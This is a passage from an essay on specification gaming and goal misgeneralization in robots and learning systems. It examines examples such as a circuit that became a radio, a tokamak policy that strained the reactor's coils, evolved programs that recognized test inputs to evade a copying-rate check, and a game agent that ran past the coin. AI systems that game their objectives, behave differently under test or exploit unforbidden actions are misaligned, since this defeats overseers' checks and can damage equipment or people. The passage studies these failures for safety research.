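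A single machine that changes its method when the usual one stops working would be better evidence of goal pursuit. Cully and colleagues built a physical robot that does this. When it detects that it has slowed down, it tries the stored gait with the most promising predicted speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and repeats the process until a gait reaches at least 90 percent of the best speed it still predicts. With one leg missing, the robot's usual gait reached 0.04 metres per second, while the gaits it found typically reached 0.21. Across four kinds of leg damage, it needed about a minute and eight trials.

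This robot pursues a goal in the modest but useful sense that it measures a result, compares it with a prediction and tries something else if the result is poor. Its goal is a high speed, as estimated with a depth camera. Its flexibility is useful when the estimate is right, but would make it more troublesome if the camera were wrong, because it would keep trying gaits until it settled on one that only looked fast.

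Other algorithms have produced similar gaits. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020), a simulated six-legged robot trained with reinforcement learning often flipped over and walked upside down. A simulated humanoid described by Dharna and colleagues fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with almost no foot contact, after its designers removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot's body dropped too low. This suggests that such results do not depend on one kind of algorithm, although they do depend on the body. The six-legged robot could walk upside down only because its lower legs extended above its knees.

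### More means outside the simulator

A robot that leaves the simulator can no longer exploit errors in the simulated physics, so the premise that the physical world offers more ways to pursue a goal is wrong in this respect.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that moving from simulation to the real world does not eliminate specification gaming. They discuss a simulated robot that exploited a bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. In their view, the bug matters less than the "failure of abstraction" behind it. The designers relied on a simplified picture of the world that left out something the robot could do. Designers of real systems also make such assumptions, often without noticing. The paper's example is a traffic-routing system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security flaws.

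The traffic system is hypothetical, but two experiments on physical equipment support the argument. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to wire transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to set its frequency. The score rewarded a strong, stable signal at 25,000 cycles per second, measured over two thousandths of a second, or 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating stably. It had become a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The designers had pictured a self-contained circuit and had not accounted for the radio waves in the room.

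The other experiment involved a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A policy trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils that served a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed those coils from the available actions and trained a new policy that worked without the strain.

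The tokamak case is the closest real example of the danger the argument describes, although people noticed the problem in time. The policy did what its objective required, but it used expensive hardware in a way that every engineer present knew was unwise and nobody had thought to forbid.

Krakovna's team adds that reward tampering becomes possible outside a closed simulation, because the objective exists in a computer or in people's heads, where a machine might change it. There is little evidence of this in robots. The simulated arm that learned to trigger 50 extra points used a fault that researchers had deliberately built in, and the hand that hovered in front of the camera changed what people saw but not the reward program. Both cases involve false measurements, the kind of exploit that remains when a robot leaves the simulator.

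### Slow trials and lasting harm

A body makes trial and error slower and riskier. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou and colleagues point out that having a body also makes improvements hard to verify. A robot has only partial and noisy information about what happened, and the same action can have different results, so checking whether a change helped requires repeated trials.

Suppose a team believes it has cut a robot's failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the team needs about 430 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of confirming an improvement of that size. At one minute per trial, the trials take more than 14 hours.

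The slowness of physical trials also weakens the argument, because it leads researchers to run the heaviest optimization in simulation, where it does no damage. When a robot learns on hardware, it makes few attempts, and someone is usually watching.

This separation gives only partial protection, because a robot can quickly learn a bad habit from a faulty judge in simulation and repeat it on hardware, where the consequences last. The policies that opened the wrong drawer kept their habit after the move to hardware.

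The premise about irreversible harm is true, since a broken glass stays broken, but harm can be irreversible without being severe. Rare accidents become likely over millions of actions, but their severity depends on the robot's size and speed, and on what is near it.

### Bugs that people find and fix

A sceptic can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, arguing that the cases are ordinary bugs. Engineers would then notice the strange behaviour, find the cause and fix it, as they do with every new technology.

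Researchers fixed many of these problems by changing the setup. Sims repaired his physics code, OpenAI's team added lines that made depth visible, and the tokamak team took away the dangerous coils. Lehman and colleagues report many similar repairs, after which the algorithms usually produced what the researchers had wanted. In the OSCAR-6 case, the strange movement even helped the researchers by revealing that a motor was off.

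Some fixes took several attempts. Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs, wanted to stop them from copying themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Some programs evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. The next programs only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so one that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. His third method, which tracked copying rates across generations, worked.

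In another project, William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration without a working fix.

The sceptic's reply also depends on people noticing the fault. Collected anecdotes include only the exploits that someone discovered, so they can't show how common gaming is or how much of it goes unnoticed. Moriarty and Miikkulainen found the disabled motor because training was slow. If the networks had learned the whipping movement quickly, the researchers might have had no reason to check the motor based on the scores alone.

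Automatic detection might substitute for human attention. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. A perfect detector would always rate a gaming policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. The best result on the traffic tasks was about 89 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

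In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website where DeepMind had reposted the 2020 article, Krakovna wrote that sufficiently advanced agents need general solutions to these problems instead of ad hoc ones. The reasoning is that each repair closes one gap, while a more capable optimizer may find gaps that nobody has thought of. This is plausible, and the NetHack loophole is an example of such a gap, but no experiment has shown that case-by-case repair fails beyond some level of capability.

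Fixing failures after they appear works well when they are frequent, easy to see and do little harm, as most failures in simulation are. It works poorly for rare, serious failures, because the first occurrence may already be an accident. Sceptics who doubt that specification gaming is dangerous therefore have a strong case about most of the failures recorded so far. The argument that it is dangerous is strongest for large robots working near people, where a failure may injure someone before engineers can correct it.

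### Whether reward becomes the robot's goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a policy during training but that the policy need not end up pursuing it. He was disputing the assumption, common in discussions of gaming, that a trained robot pursues reward.

The mathematics of training makes his point easier to see. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the network's weights in proportion to

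return × ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The return only determines how far the weights move. The ant robot's policy, for example, never receives the reward as an input. Training makes certain leg movements more likely, and nothing in the process requires the network to represent the reward at all.

If Turner is right, some frightening predictions do not follow from the cases. Learning to hover in front of a camera does not teach a robot hand to look for other ways to raise its score, such as breaking into the computer that stores the reward. Training could reinforce a break-in only if the robot had first stumbled on one or could already plan one for some other reason.

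His argument does not make gaming harmless, because a robot that opens the wrong drawer or strains a reactor can do damage whether or not it represents reward. The argument also applies less well to robots that use a score to choose their actions. While operating, a complete system with best-of-N selection optimizes the verifier's score, and the six-legged robot that tests gaits optimizes their measured speed. Whether a machine pursues its score depends on how its designers built it and cannot be inferred from the use of reward in training alone.

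### Wrong goals under correct rewards

*Goal misgeneralization* is a danger even if designers get the reward right. A policy can learn a rule that earns full reward throughout training but leads to the wrong result under new conditions. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. A program learned to play a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, still jumping skillfully over obstacles.

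The reward was correct, but it could not distinguish between two rules. Suppose that a robot earns a point for putting a red cup in the sink, and the red cup always stands on the left. "Take the red cup" and "take the left cup" lead to the same actions in every training episode, so both rules have the same return:

J(red cup) = J(left cup)

Training then does not favor the intended rule, and the network may learn whichever rule is simpler. If the cups later change places, the other rule fails every time.

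Lehman and colleagues describe a very similar earlier case. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The fitness function correctly rewarded eating food and avoiding poison, but food and poison always appeared in alternation. The best networks ignored the objects almost entirely and alternated between eating and not eating. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

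The argument does not need the premise that designers specify objectives imperfectly, because goal misgeneralization can produce a policy that competently does the wrong thing even when the objective is correct. But the remedy is more familiar, since designers can vary the training conditions until a policy that follows the wrong rule no longer earns full reward.

Adding the missing conditions to training is easy with a coin in a game or a cup on a counter, but harder when the conditions are dangerous, such as a person stepping into the path of a moving arm. Teams have good reason not to stage many such situations on hardware, so the robot has to learn about them from simulation or recorded data. If the simulation and data also omit these situations, the robot gets no experience of how to respond, even with a perfect reward.
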